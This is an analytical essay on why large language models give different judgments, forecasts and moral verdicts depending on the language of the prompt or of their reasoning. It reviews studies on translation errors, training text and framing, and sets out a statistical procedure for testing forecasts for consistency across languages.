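Two recommendations can differ because the model estimates a different probability or because it treats the same probability differently. Suppose evacuating a town costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of losses if a river floods. On average, evacuation saves money when the chance of a flood is above 10 percent. A risk-averse adviser would recommend evacuating at a lower probability, such as 5 percent.

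Suppose a model recommends evacuation in Japanese but not in English. It may have put the chance of a flood at 12 percent in Japanese and 8 percent in English, and used a 10 percent threshold for evacuation in both. Or it may have estimated 8 percent in both languages, but used a threshold of 5 percent in Japanese and 10 percent in English. We can't tell which happened from the recommendations alone. The difference matters because we could use a record of past floods to judge which estimate was better, but the town can't learn from any record how cautious it ought to be.

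Some explanations in Touchent's game suggest that values differed between languages. In the desperate version, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in both English and Japanese that Alpha would certainly lose without a launch. In English it then justified launching, but in Japanese it wrote that killing Beta's civilians crossed a moral line and accepted defeat. In the dominant version, beliefs may have differed too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 justified a launch in one English explanation as a way to remove the remaining uncertainty, but correctly observed in a Japanese one that Alpha could not lose if it chose level 8. The explanations probably came after the decisions, so they are weak evidence of what caused the decisions.

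One way to isolate attitudes to risk is to state the probabilities in the prompt. Payne (2025) did this in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, where five models judged a border dispute in English and in French. Negotiating secured half a point of territory for certain, matching the other side's move had a 50 percent chance of securing one point, and escalating had a 25 percent chance of securing two, so each option was worth half a point on average. The country stood to gain territory in one version and was trying to prevent a loss in the other.

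| Choice | Possible gain, English | Possible gain, French | Possible loss, English | Possible loss, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 67.5% | 40.0% | 25.2% | 24.8% |
| Match | 32.5% | 56.7% | 74.8% | 68.8% |
| Escalate | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 6.4% |

Payne emphasises that the models sometimes escalated in French but never in English. They escalated in only 12 of the 245 French decisions. The larger difference was in the version about gains, where 32.5 percent of choices were risky in English and 60 percent in French. In the version about losses, about 75 percent were risky in both languages.

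The stated odds were the same throughout, so different estimates of success probably don't explain the change, unless the models ignored the odds. The models may still have assumed different consequences that the points didn't cover, such as casualties or allies' reactions. The French translation may also have made the options sound different. The table combines five models, so one or two of them could account for much of the change.

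Changing how a choice is framed within one language can matter as much as changing the language. In English, the models Payne tested made risky choices 42 percentage points more often when they faced a loss than when they faced a gain. In French the gap was only 15 points, which resembles the weaker framing effect in people who use a foreign language. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that wording a choice as a loss instead of a gain cut the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 points, depending on the model. A translator who turns "save 200 people" into "prevent 200 deaths" might alter the model's advice even if the language itself had no effect.

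Another approach is to ask for the assessment and the recommendation separately. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a 38-year-old with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model rated the severity from 1 to 10 and recommended the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. The instructions were always in English and required the model to give its reasoning in English, so only the language of the patient's description changed. Wong then repeated the test, adding that the patient was in the United States. Each rate comes from 30 runs.

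| Language of the description | Average severity | Sent to the emergency room | Sent there when the patient is in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 47% |

The severity ratings were nearly identical, but the advice differed. Wong argues that the model used the language to guess where the patient lived, which the description didn't say, and followed that country's medical customs, such as seeing a clinic doctor first in Japan. When an English description placed the patient in Tokyo, the model recommended the emergency room in only 7 percent of runs, which supports this explanation. Such a guess could be sensible for a patient in Japan but dangerous for a Japanese speaker in California.

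Location cannot fully explain the differences, because recommendations ranged from 40 percent in English to 97 percent in Chinese even when every patient was in the United States. Equal severity ratings also do not prove that the model's probability estimates were equal, since a model could rate two cases 8 out of 10 while giving different chances of a dangerous cause. Wong tested only one model and one set of symptoms.

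Language can also change recommendations that involve no stated risk. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models decide whether a user should accept money to wait an extra hour for an appointment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet required about €11 in English, €30 in Dutch and €6 in Chinese. Llama 3.3 accepted about €1 in English but turned down offers of up to €1,000 in Chinese. The payment and the wait were both definite, so these differences look more like changes in how the models valued the user's time, or failures to handle the question, than changes in a forecast. The models answered only yes or no, which makes it hard to tell these explanations apart.

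Beliefs matter more when the outcome depends on what others do. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had models play a game in which players can contribute to a shared pot that grows and is then divided among everyone. It reports that cooperation often fell faster and further with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones, and suggests that the models interpreted other players' early selfishness more pessimistically in Vietnamese. The models may equally have expected the same behaviour in both languages but been less willing to risk being exploited in Vietnamese. Asking each model how much it expected the others to contribute would help distinguish these explanations.

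*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) uses a design that could help show whether language changes a model's estimate of risk or its attitude to risk when it gives investment advice. The model sees price trends, rates the market's overall risk from 0 to 100, and then divides money between assets with low, medium and high volatility. If a researcher ran this test in two languages and the risk ratings differed, a changed estimate could explain a change in the investments. If the ratings matched but the model bought more of the volatile assets in one language, a changed attitude to risk would be the more likely explanation.

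## What causes the difference?

Changing the language could affect a model's judgment when it reads the question, when it reasons, or both. Li and colleagues varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately, and found that both matter. The reasons are less clear. The main candidates are differences in training text, weaker comprehension or reasoning outside English, shorter reasoning, a role that the model adopts along with the language, and the associations of particular words.

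### The language of the question or of the reasoning?

Li and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-4, in all four combinations of English and Chinese. They used 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 that they adapted from a Chinese benchmark, and had language models translate each set into the other language. In each dilemma, a narrator describes a conflict and the model decides whether the narrator acted wrongly. We call a decision that the narrator acted wrongly a harsh verdict.

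Let *Y*(*s*, *r*) be the percentage of harsh verdicts when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*. With E for English and C for Chinese, the two effects are:

input effect = ½ ( |*Y*(C, E) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(E, C)| )

reasoning effect = ½ ( |*Y*(E, C) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(C, E)| )

Each formula changes one language while holding the other fixed, then averages the size of the change, whatever its direction. For example, these are the harsh verdicts of Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, on the Reddit dilemmas:

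| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the story's language moved the rate by 2.5 and 2.8 points, for an input effect of about 2.7. Changing the reasoning language moved it by 21.2 and 26.5 points, for a reasoning effect of about 23.9. Ernie is an extreme case, but the reasoning effect was also about twice as large on average. The share of individual verdicts that flipped gives a different picture:

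| Average of nine models | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Change in harsh rate from reasoning language | 7.16 points | 6.88 points |
| Change in harsh rate from input language | 3.46 points | 3.34 points |
| Verdicts flipped by reasoning language | 17.8% | 13.1% |
| Verdicts flipped by input language | 18.3% | 16.1% |

The two changes flipped about the same number of verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas, but changing the input language flipped more on the Chinese dilemmas, and far more for four of the nine models.

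Both results can be true because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate. Changing the story's language flipped 28.0 percent of Ernie's Reddit verdicts but changed the harsh rate by only 2.7 points, so roughly 15 of every 100 verdicts moved one way and 13 the other. Changing the reasoning language flipped slightly more, 32.1 percent, but about 28 of every 100 verdicts became more lenient and only four became harsher.

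The same pattern appears across models. In 13,017 pairs of answers that differed only in reasoning language, 19.34 percent of verdicts flipped, and in 67.9 percent of those flips the verdict reached by reasoning in Chinese was the more lenient one. The net shift towards leniency is 0.1934 × (0.679 − 0.321) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points. Chinese stories made some models harsher and others more lenient.

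The input language therefore matters as much as the reasoning language to someone asking about a single dilemma. The reasoning language matters more to someone who uses a model to judge thousands of cases and looks at the overall rate.

The "twice as large" figure is less certain than the direction of the result. I applied the formulas to the rates that Li and colleagues publish for each model. On the Reddit dilemmas, this gives a reasoning effect of 11.3 points and an input effect of 7.2. On the Chinese dilemmas, the reasoning effect is 6.2 points and the input effect is 2.0. Some of the published figures are almost certainly wrong. Grok-4's harsh rate on English stories reportedly moved by 19.2 points when the reasoning language changed, although only 12.0 percent of its verdicts flipped. A rate can't move by more than the share of verdicts that changed.

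The ratio also depends on three models that often ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among those three, the effects were 10.7 points for reasoning and 3.1 for input. Among the six models that nearly always complied, they were 5.2 and 3.5. The reasoning effect was still larger than the input effect when Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit test with a different translator, Google Translate. The eight models they could run had average effects of 7.8 points for reasoning and 3.4 for input.

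Each condition ran only once, so some of these flips may be run-to-run variation. That would distort the flip counts more than the rates, because random changes mostly cancel out in the rates. If a tenth of the 847 Reddit verdicts changed at random, those changes could account for more than half of the flips but would typically move the total by only about 9 verdicts (√85), or one percentage point.

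Li and colleagues also asked whether the models' priorities changed or only their severity. Five language models rated how much each story involved considerations such as harm, loyalty and purity. A regression then estimated how strongly each consideration affected a model's verdicts:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

*P* is the chance of a harsh verdict, each *x* is the rating for one consideration, and each β after β₀ is that consideration's weight. β₀ sets the model's severity when all the ratings are zero. The order of the weights changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Severity changed much more. On English stories, Ernie's β₀ fell from 0.218 with English reasoning to −0.729 with Chinese reasoning, which lowers the baseline chance of a harsh verdict from 55 to 33 percent.

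The models therefore seem to weigh factors similarly in both languages but apply a different threshold for blame in each. This is tentative because the correlation compares only a few weights per model, and the raters agreed well only about harm.

### Different training text

A model learns Chinese mostly from Chinese text, which may describe the same events and people differently from English text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this difference affects answers. It studied news that the Chinese government had scripted or had helped distribute through an app that teaches official ideology.

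They first looked for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. Of its 189 million Chinese documents, 1.64 percent shared long passages with the state material. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread elsewhere on the web.

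Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state material. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included them.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training Llama 2, an older open-weight model, further on Chinese documents. Nearly 80 percent of the time, a version trained on 6,400 scripted news articles answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

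The extra training affected answers most in Chinese. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. It had some effect in English as well. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the model more favourable, but less than scripted news did, so part of the effect may come from Chinese text in general.

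The commercial models behaved as this explanation predicts. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English versions of the same questions, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China's politics, compared with about half the time on other questions.

In a similar test with a language model as the judge, the difference was larger for more capable models. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer in 72.6 percent of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, and in 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers also favoured governments more in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues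 report similar results from their audits of the newest commercial models available in spring 2026.

The Llama experiment shows that training text can make a model's answers differ by language, and the audits make it likely that this happens in commercial models. But these studies measured opinions about governments. Scripted political news can't easily explain why models are more lenient about family disputes when they reason in Chinese, though other differences between Chinese and English writing might.

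Farid and colleagues looked for the sources of moral judgments more directly. They used a tool that searches the public training data of OLMo-2-32B for phrases from the model's answers. Among the matching web documents with a known address, the share in the same language as the answer was about 97 percent for English, 89 percent for Chinese and 85 percent for Spanish. The kind of source also varied, with one large web crawl supplying more than 90 percent of the matches for English answers but only 18 percent for Russian ones.

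This is weak evidence about causes. A search for exact Chinese phrases will find mostly Chinese documents, whatever shaped the model's judgment. Only about 3 percent of the text in the English answers matched the training documents word for word, and the shares in other languages were similarly low. Most matches were in the reasoning rather than the verdict. Farid and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment.

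### Weaker comprehension or reasoning

A model may also give a different answer because it misunderstands the question. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* measures how much such misunderstandings matter in mathematics and science. In one example, Qwen3-4B was confused by a Swahili problem and overlooked that one of the oranges in it was bad.

The 2025 paper tested comprehension by inserting a correct English translation of the question at the start of the model's reasoning. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili on easier mathematics problems from 29.3 to 88.0 percent. The model already reasoned mostly in English, so the improvement comes from understanding the question better. The paper also tested for mistakes in the final reply by scoring the answer in the reasoning instead, which gave 31.7 percent without the translation and 90.1 percent with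 it.

The contribution of comprehension is the average gain from adding the translation under the two scoring methods:

½ [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] ≈ 58.6 points

The model scored 96.5 percent in English, so the full gap was 67.2 points. Comprehension explains about 87 percent of that gap and, by the same method, the final reply explains about 3 percent. The paper attributes the remaining 10 percent to reasoning, without a direct test of its effect.

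Comprehension matters less in widely used languages. The translation raised accuracy from 85.3 to 91.5 percent in Japanese but only from 93.9 to 94.7 percent in Spanish.

A model may reason less well in some languages even when it understands the question. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept the question the same and set the reasoning language by supplying the opening words of the model's reasoning. The table shows the average accuracy of four open-weight models on 500 competition mathematics problems.

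| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% |
| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% |

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. The smallest model lost 42 points when it reasoned in Japanese, while QwQ-32B lost less than three points in every language except Swahili and Telugu. Newer models may lose even less.

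*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of reasoning in English grew with task difficulty, from school mathematics to graduate-level science. QwQ-32B checked its work and abandoned failed approaches more often in English, which may help explain its higher accuracy in that language.

However, a model that reasons in English can mistranslate the question. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify wrong answers that came from mistranslation. On school mathematics, these made up 77 percent of QwQ-32B's errors for low-resource languages and 30 percent for high-resource ones. English also has less of an advantage on questions about local customs. Tam and colleagues found that using the local language improved scores by 1.0 point on average for southern Europe and 2.9 points for Oceania.

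Weaker ability in Hindi could plausibly explain the erratic moral verdicts from Farid and colleagues' models, but weaker ability in Chinese fits the English–Chinese results poorly. The models in Tam and colleagues' test lost less than two points when they reasoned in Chinese, and several of Li and colleagues' models come from Chinese developers. Poor comprehension also doesn't explain why two-thirds of the flips were towards leniency, unless models that misunderstand a story tend to excuse its narrator.

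### Shorter reasoning

Models often write less in some languages than in others. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese output typically had a quarter as many characters as the English. Lenient verdicts also tended to have shorter explanations, so Chinese reasoning might be more lenient because the model considers fewer objections to what the narrator did.

Part of the difference in length comes from the writing systems. An English word takes several letters, while its Chinese equivalent is often one or two characters, so a Chinese translation of an English text might well have only a third or a quarter as many characters. The Chinese reasoning may therefore contain nearly as many steps as the English. Counting the separate arguments in each trace would be a fairer comparison than counting characters.

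Two traces of equal length can also differ in content. Tam and colleagues found that Chinese reasoning was more likely to break a problem into smaller goals, while English reasoning more often worked backwards from the desired result. They suggest that each language activates its own way of solving problems. However, their findings are correlations on mathematics problems and don't show that either habit changes a moral verdict or a forecast.

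More reasoning seems to change only some judgments. It made GPT-4 more willing to wait for a larger reward in Goli and Singh's test, but barely changed the models' best estimates in Kauk's survey. If the amount of reasoning has so little effect on a forecast, a language can't change the forecast much by shortening the reasoning. The amount of reasoning may matter more for questions where models can't repeat a familiar figure.

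A planned experiment would separate the effect of language from the effect of reasoning length. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) is a protocol, with no results yet, for testing every combination of input and reasoning language under three fixed limits on reasoning length. Researchers will group answers by the language they assigned, even when the model switches to another. Discarding those answers would bias the results if models switched mainly on hard questions.

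The limits are in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A sentence can take many more tokens in Telugu than in English, so the same limit can allow less reasoning in Telugu.

### A role that comes with the language

An instruction about language may also give a model a character to play. Li and colleagues told models "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", and used a matching instruction for English. A model given the Chinese instruction might judge the dilemma as it predicts a Chinese person would.

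One result suggests that the instruction itself affects the verdicts. Ernie never obeyed the instruction to reason in English when it read the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese. Yet 43.6 percent of its verdicts were harsh when it was told to reason in English, compared with 31.5 percent when it was told to reason in Chinese. If it reasoned in Chinese both times, the language of its reasoning can't explain the 12-point difference. The difference probably comes from telling the model to be a native English speaker or to answer in English.

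Li and colleagues tried to remove the role by telling three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same ethical principles as in English. The flip rate, measured against each model's answers to an ordinary English prompt, fell from 50.0 to 36.7 percent for Ernie, from 28.6 to 25.0 percent for Qwen and from 11.5 to 7.7 percent for Claude. The test used only 30 stories, so these drops amount to four verdicts for Ernie and apparently one each for Qwen and Claude. With so few stories and no repeated runs, the test can't show how much of the effect comes from playing a role.

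Touchent's language instructions didn't mention a native speaker, but they still changed the nuclear decisions. The model could have inferred a role from the language, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

A model may also infer from the language where the events take place. In one Reddit dilemma, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. The model's verdict went against her in English but supported her in Chinese, partly on the grounds that sharing a bathroom this way "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the original story suggests that the family is Chinese. Similarly, in Wong's medical test, the language used to describe a patient's symptoms changed the advice but not the severity rating.

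Some of Li and colleagues' translations made such guesses more likely. They asked for natural, colloquial Chinese, adapted to the culture where appropriate, and in one story, YouTube clips became videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. A reader of that version would reasonably assume the narrator lives in China. The input effect therefore includes some changes to the story itself.

### Associations of particular words

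A word can suggest a judgment that its translation doesn't. Samway and colleagues' mistranslation of "power" described a collapsing government instead of an electricity cut, and the Chinese for "Xi Jinping's approach to governance" sounded more admiring than the English. Even an accurate translation can have different associations from the original. The Japanese word for a nuclear weapon, for example, may appear near accounts of Hiroshima more often than the English one.

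Models learn these associations from their training text, so this explanation overlaps with the one about state media. But another accurate translation of the question might remove an effect that comes from a particular word, while rewording shouldn't matter much if the model has absorbed a different account of Chinese politics.

The evidence for such effects is mostly indirect. Touchent sorted the models' explanations by keywords, such as "dominant strategy" for arguments about winning and "genocide" for moral ones. The lists differed by language, so a longer or better-chosen Japanese list could match more moral arguments even if the models made just as many in English.

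Changing the translator is a better test. With the original translations of the Reddit dilemmas, harsh verdicts were 5.6 points less common when everything was in Chinese than when it was in English. With Google Translate, the difference was 2.6 points. This drop could be due to chance, but wording might account for a good part of the difference between the languages.

Li and colleagues also checked whether verdicts differ when the English and Chinese reasoning say much the same thing. In the quarter of pairs whose reasoning was most similar in meaning, according to an automatic measure, 14.5 percent of verdicts still flipped, compared with 19.3 percent overall. This could mean that the language affects the verdict even when the reasoning is similar. But two reasoning traces about the same story may score as similar even if they weigh the facts differently, and some of these verdicts might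 also have flipped between two English runs.

### Telling the causes apart in forecasts

No study has tested these explanations on forecasts, but they predict different patterns.

| Cause | Expected pattern in forecasts | Change that should shrink the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Shifts in a predictable direction on subjects that the two languages' media cover differently | Giving the model the same evidence in both conditions |
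| Weaker comprehension or reasoning | Less accurate forecasts, mostly in low-resource languages | Adding a correct English translation, or reasoning in English |
| Shorter reasoning | Forecasts that make less use of the details, in any language | Matching the number of reasoning steps |
| A role or assumed setting | Forecasts closer to what people in that country expect | Stating the same role and location in both languages |
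| Word associations | Shifts that depend on the translation | Using several translations of each question |

For example, a model might be asked whether a government will lose the next election. If most of the press in the language it reasons in is loyal to that government, differences in training text should make the model expect the government to survive, but shouldn't change its forecasts about earthquakes in another country. Poor comprehension might make the model overlook the question's deadline or confuse losing seats with losing office, which would make some forecasts too high and others too low. If the language changes the answer by leading the model to adopt a role, such as a local analyst, then asking for a local analyst's view in English should also change the answer.

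An experiment could start with a few hundred questions in two languages, test every combination of input and reasoning language, and send each prompt at least twice. It could then add the changes in the last column one at a time. If a change removes most of the gap, that suggests the corresponding cause is at work, although several causes may act together. For instance, an English translation could help a model understand the question, but it also adds English words with their own associations. Testing several English paraphrases would show how much the wording matters when comprehension isn't a problem.

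Researchers can do most of this without waiting for events to happen, because they can compare the forecasts with each other. Kauk's data suggest that a single estimate varies by about four percentage points between runs. If other questions are similar, the difference between two single estimates varies by about 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points, and its average over 200 questions has a standard error of 5.7/√200 ≈ 0.4 points. A consistent shift of two points between languages would then be easy to detect.

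Shifts in opposite directions would cancel in that average, as the flips did in the moral verdicts. To detect them, researchers would also need to average the size of the differences, ignoring direction, and compare the result with the same figure for two identical English runs. They would need known outcomes only to test the prediction that forecasts become less accurate.

A further test could show whether the content of the reasoning causes the difference. Zhao and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written in one language, inserted it into a prompt in another, and asked for an immediate answer. In one version, they first translated all the reasoning into English. Accuracy depended on which reasoning the model received, but also on the language of the reasoning and the language of the prompt.

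The same method would work for forecasts. Suppose a model reads an English question and gives a probability of 30 percent after reasoning in English and 45 percent after reasoning in Japanese. A researcher could translate the Japanese reasoning into English, delete any probability it states, and ask the model for a new estimate based on the translation. An estimate near 45 percent would mean the arguments and facts in the Japanese reasoning had caused the difference. If the estimate returned to about 30 percent, the more likely cause would be the Japanese wording or the instruction to use Japanese.

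## How can consistency across languages be checked?

A model should give the same probability to a forecasting question asked in two languages, so a researcher can check its consistency before the outcome is known. Showing that a difference comes from the language is hard, because translation errors, chance and unequal background information can also produce one.

### A test procedure

The steps below compare English with Japanese, using questions such as whether the Bank of Japan will raise its policy rate before July 2027.

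1. Choose questions with clear resolution rules. Each should state the event, the deadline with its time zone, and the source that will settle it, such as the bank's own announcement.
2. Translate each question by at least two routes, such as a professional translator and a language model. Ask bilingual people who haven't seen the forecasts to compare each version with the original. Write a second English wording too, to measure how much rewording alone changes the forecast.
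3. Keep everything else the same. State today's date, ask for a percentage in every version, and supply the same background material. Turn off web search, since a search in Japanese would find different articles.
4. Test all four combinations of input and reasoning language, with an equally explicit instruction about the reasoning language in each.
5. Run language-identification software on the reasoning to see whether the model complied, and report how often it did. If the developer hides the reasoning, the test can only measure the effect of the instruction.
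6. Send every prompt several times, each in a new conversation. A model that can see its English answer may simply repeat it in Japanese.
7. Convert the probabilities to log-odds, average the runs, and subtract the English average from the Japanese one for each question.
8. When the events resolve, compare the Brier scores question by question.

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They matter because equal gaps in percentage points can be very different changes in the odds. Going from 30 to 40 percent multiplies the odds by about 1.6, a log-odds gap of 0.44, while going from 1 to 11 percent multiplies them by about 12, a gap of 2.50. Answers of 0 or 100 percent have no finite log-odds, so the researcher should decide in advance to treat them as, say, 0.5 and 99.5 percent.

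Researchers can also test the analysis itself by running the English prompts twice and treating the second batch as if it were another language. If the analysis keeps finding a difference between the two batches, something is wrong with it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a "null test" of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model.

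### Translation errors

Even professional translations can contain enough errors to create a false gap in scores between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) re-examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals had translated from English into ten languages. GPT-5 first scored 97.6 percent in English and 80.0 percent in French. About 10 points of that gap arose because the software that read the answers misinterpreted French number formats, such as "2.000" for two thousand. Correcting faulty questions raised the French score by another 8.4 points and the English score by 2.0, leaving a gap of 1.2 points.

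Some of the errors were subtle. In one German version, a discount on every second glass became a discount on every glass after the first. Another version changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models still answered correctly, as if it said Tuesday. Peter and colleagues therefore found the error only by reading the question. A similar error in a forecasting question could move the deadline by two days without making the probability look wrong.

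Peter and colleagues found most of the faulty translations by looking for questions that several strong models got wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these again, and repeated the process if the models still failed. This tends to shrink the gap between languages, because a bad translation that happens to help the models is never rechecked. Someone testing forecasts could make the same mistake by rechecking only the questions where forecasts differ widely between languages. It is safer to finish the translations before collecting any forecasts.

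Translation also matters in more recent tests. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on tasks involving apps such as email and calendars, in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. Success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower outside English, depending on the agent. The paper attributes 55 percent of the gap to the agents, 35 percent to translation defects and 10 percent to the automated grader. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) also found that translation errors were associated with lower accuracy, even after accounting for faults in the English originals.

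A translation can lose information without containing an obvious mistake. The linguists who worked with Caciolai and colleagues traced some of the most serious errors in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian to missing articles and plural markings, which led agents to do more than the task required. In the same way, a translated forecasting question about whether a country will launch "missiles" could leave it unclear whether one missile counts. A second language model reviewed the translations, but it changed fewer than 9 percent of the passages and did not measurably improve them, which is a reason to have bilingual people check translations.

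Back-translation is a partial check on whether translation changed a prompt's wording. *XLGoBench* (2026) translated prompts from its worst-performing languages back into English, then compared models' results on these and on the original English prompts. It concludes that phrasing errors did not cause the performance gaps between languages. A forecaster could do the same. If the back-translated English produced a different forecast, that would suggest the wording had changed. A matching forecast wouldn't show that the translation was accurate, because back-translation can restore a meaning that the translation lost, as with the word for "power" in Samway and colleagues' hurricane scenario.

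### A worked example

Suppose a model answers the Bank of Japan question five times in each language, with these results:

| | Five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.28, 0.31, 0.35, 0.30, 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.034 |
| Japanese | 0.38, 0.44, 0.41, 0.36, 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.031 |

The runs vary by about three percentage points, slightly less than the four that Kauk's survey of AI risk estimates implies. The standard error of the gap between the means is

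√(0.034²/5 + 0.031²/5) ≈ 0.0205

The gap of 0.10 is therefore about 4.9 standard errors. With only five runs in each language, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in a thousand tries. In log-odds, the means are −0.85 and −0.41, and the gap is 4.8 standard errors.

The Japanese prompt almost certainly produces higher forecasts on the Bank of Japan question, but that is weak evidence about other questions. The Japanese wording might make a rate rise sound more imminent, or the model might have learned more about the bank's plans from Japanese text. On a question about a Brazilian election, the Japanese forecast could just as easily be lower. A thousand more runs on the Bank of Japan question would measure that gap more precisely, but wouldn't show how the prompt language affects forecasts on other questions.

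### How many questions, and how many runs?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the uncertainty in a model's average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from random variation in the answers. The same reasoning applies to the average gap between two languages. Let *n* be the number of questions and *K* the number of runs per language. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, and τ the standard deviation of the true gap between questions. If the questions are independent, then

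standard error of the average gap = √((τ² + 2σ²/*K*)/*n*)

In the worked example, σ is about 0.15 on the log-odds scale. We can't estimate τ from one question, so we assume it is 0.5. The table shows five ways to allocate 1,000 answers.

| Questions | Runs per language | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.02 |

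An average shift of 0.1 in log-odds would turn a 30 percent forecast into about 32 percent. That shift is twice the standard error with 100 questions and about three times the standard error with 250. Adding questions helps more than adding runs, but measuring run-to-run variation requires at least two runs.

Subtracting the forecasts question by question, as in step 7, also makes the comparison more precise. Some events are much more likely than others, which affects both languages' averages but cancels out in the differences. Miller shows that this pairing lowers the variance of the average difference whenever the two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together from question to question.

 

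Related questions provide less information than independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction, the design effect, which equals 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the average number of questions in a group and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar the differences within a group are. Suppose a test has 250 questions, ten about each of 25 elections, with an ICC of 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 250 questions provide about as much information as 89 independent ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on the usual standard errors with fewer than a few hundred questions.

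Repeated runs are needed to tell a lasting gap between languages from noisier answers in one of them. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked five models factual questions ten times in each language. Averaging more runs brought the answers in different languages closer together. They estimate that for 90 to 95 percent of questions, the model's answers were more scattered in the second language but centred on the same answer. Nobody has shown that forecasts behave this way, but a gap in forecasts based on single runs could easily shrink with averaging.

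Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeating the question. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when an Indian sports organisation was founded; the correct year was 1992. At zero temperature the model always returned 1986. At the normal setting its answers varied but averaged 1991.7.

If the test finds no significant gap, the languages may still differ, because a small test can miss a large effect. The researcher should decide beforehand what gap would be too small to matter, such as 0.1 in log-odds, and call the languages equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit.

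### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

Another way to measure inconsistency is by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose the model buys and sells contracts that pay 1 if the Bank of Japan raises its rate, at prices equal to its forecasts. If it forecasts 0.30 in English and 0.40 in Japanese, a bettor can buy one contract at 0.30 and sell another at 0.40. If the rate rises, the payment from the first contract covers the payment owed on the second, and otherwise neither contract pays. The bettor keeps 0.10 either way, a riskless profit known as arbitrage.

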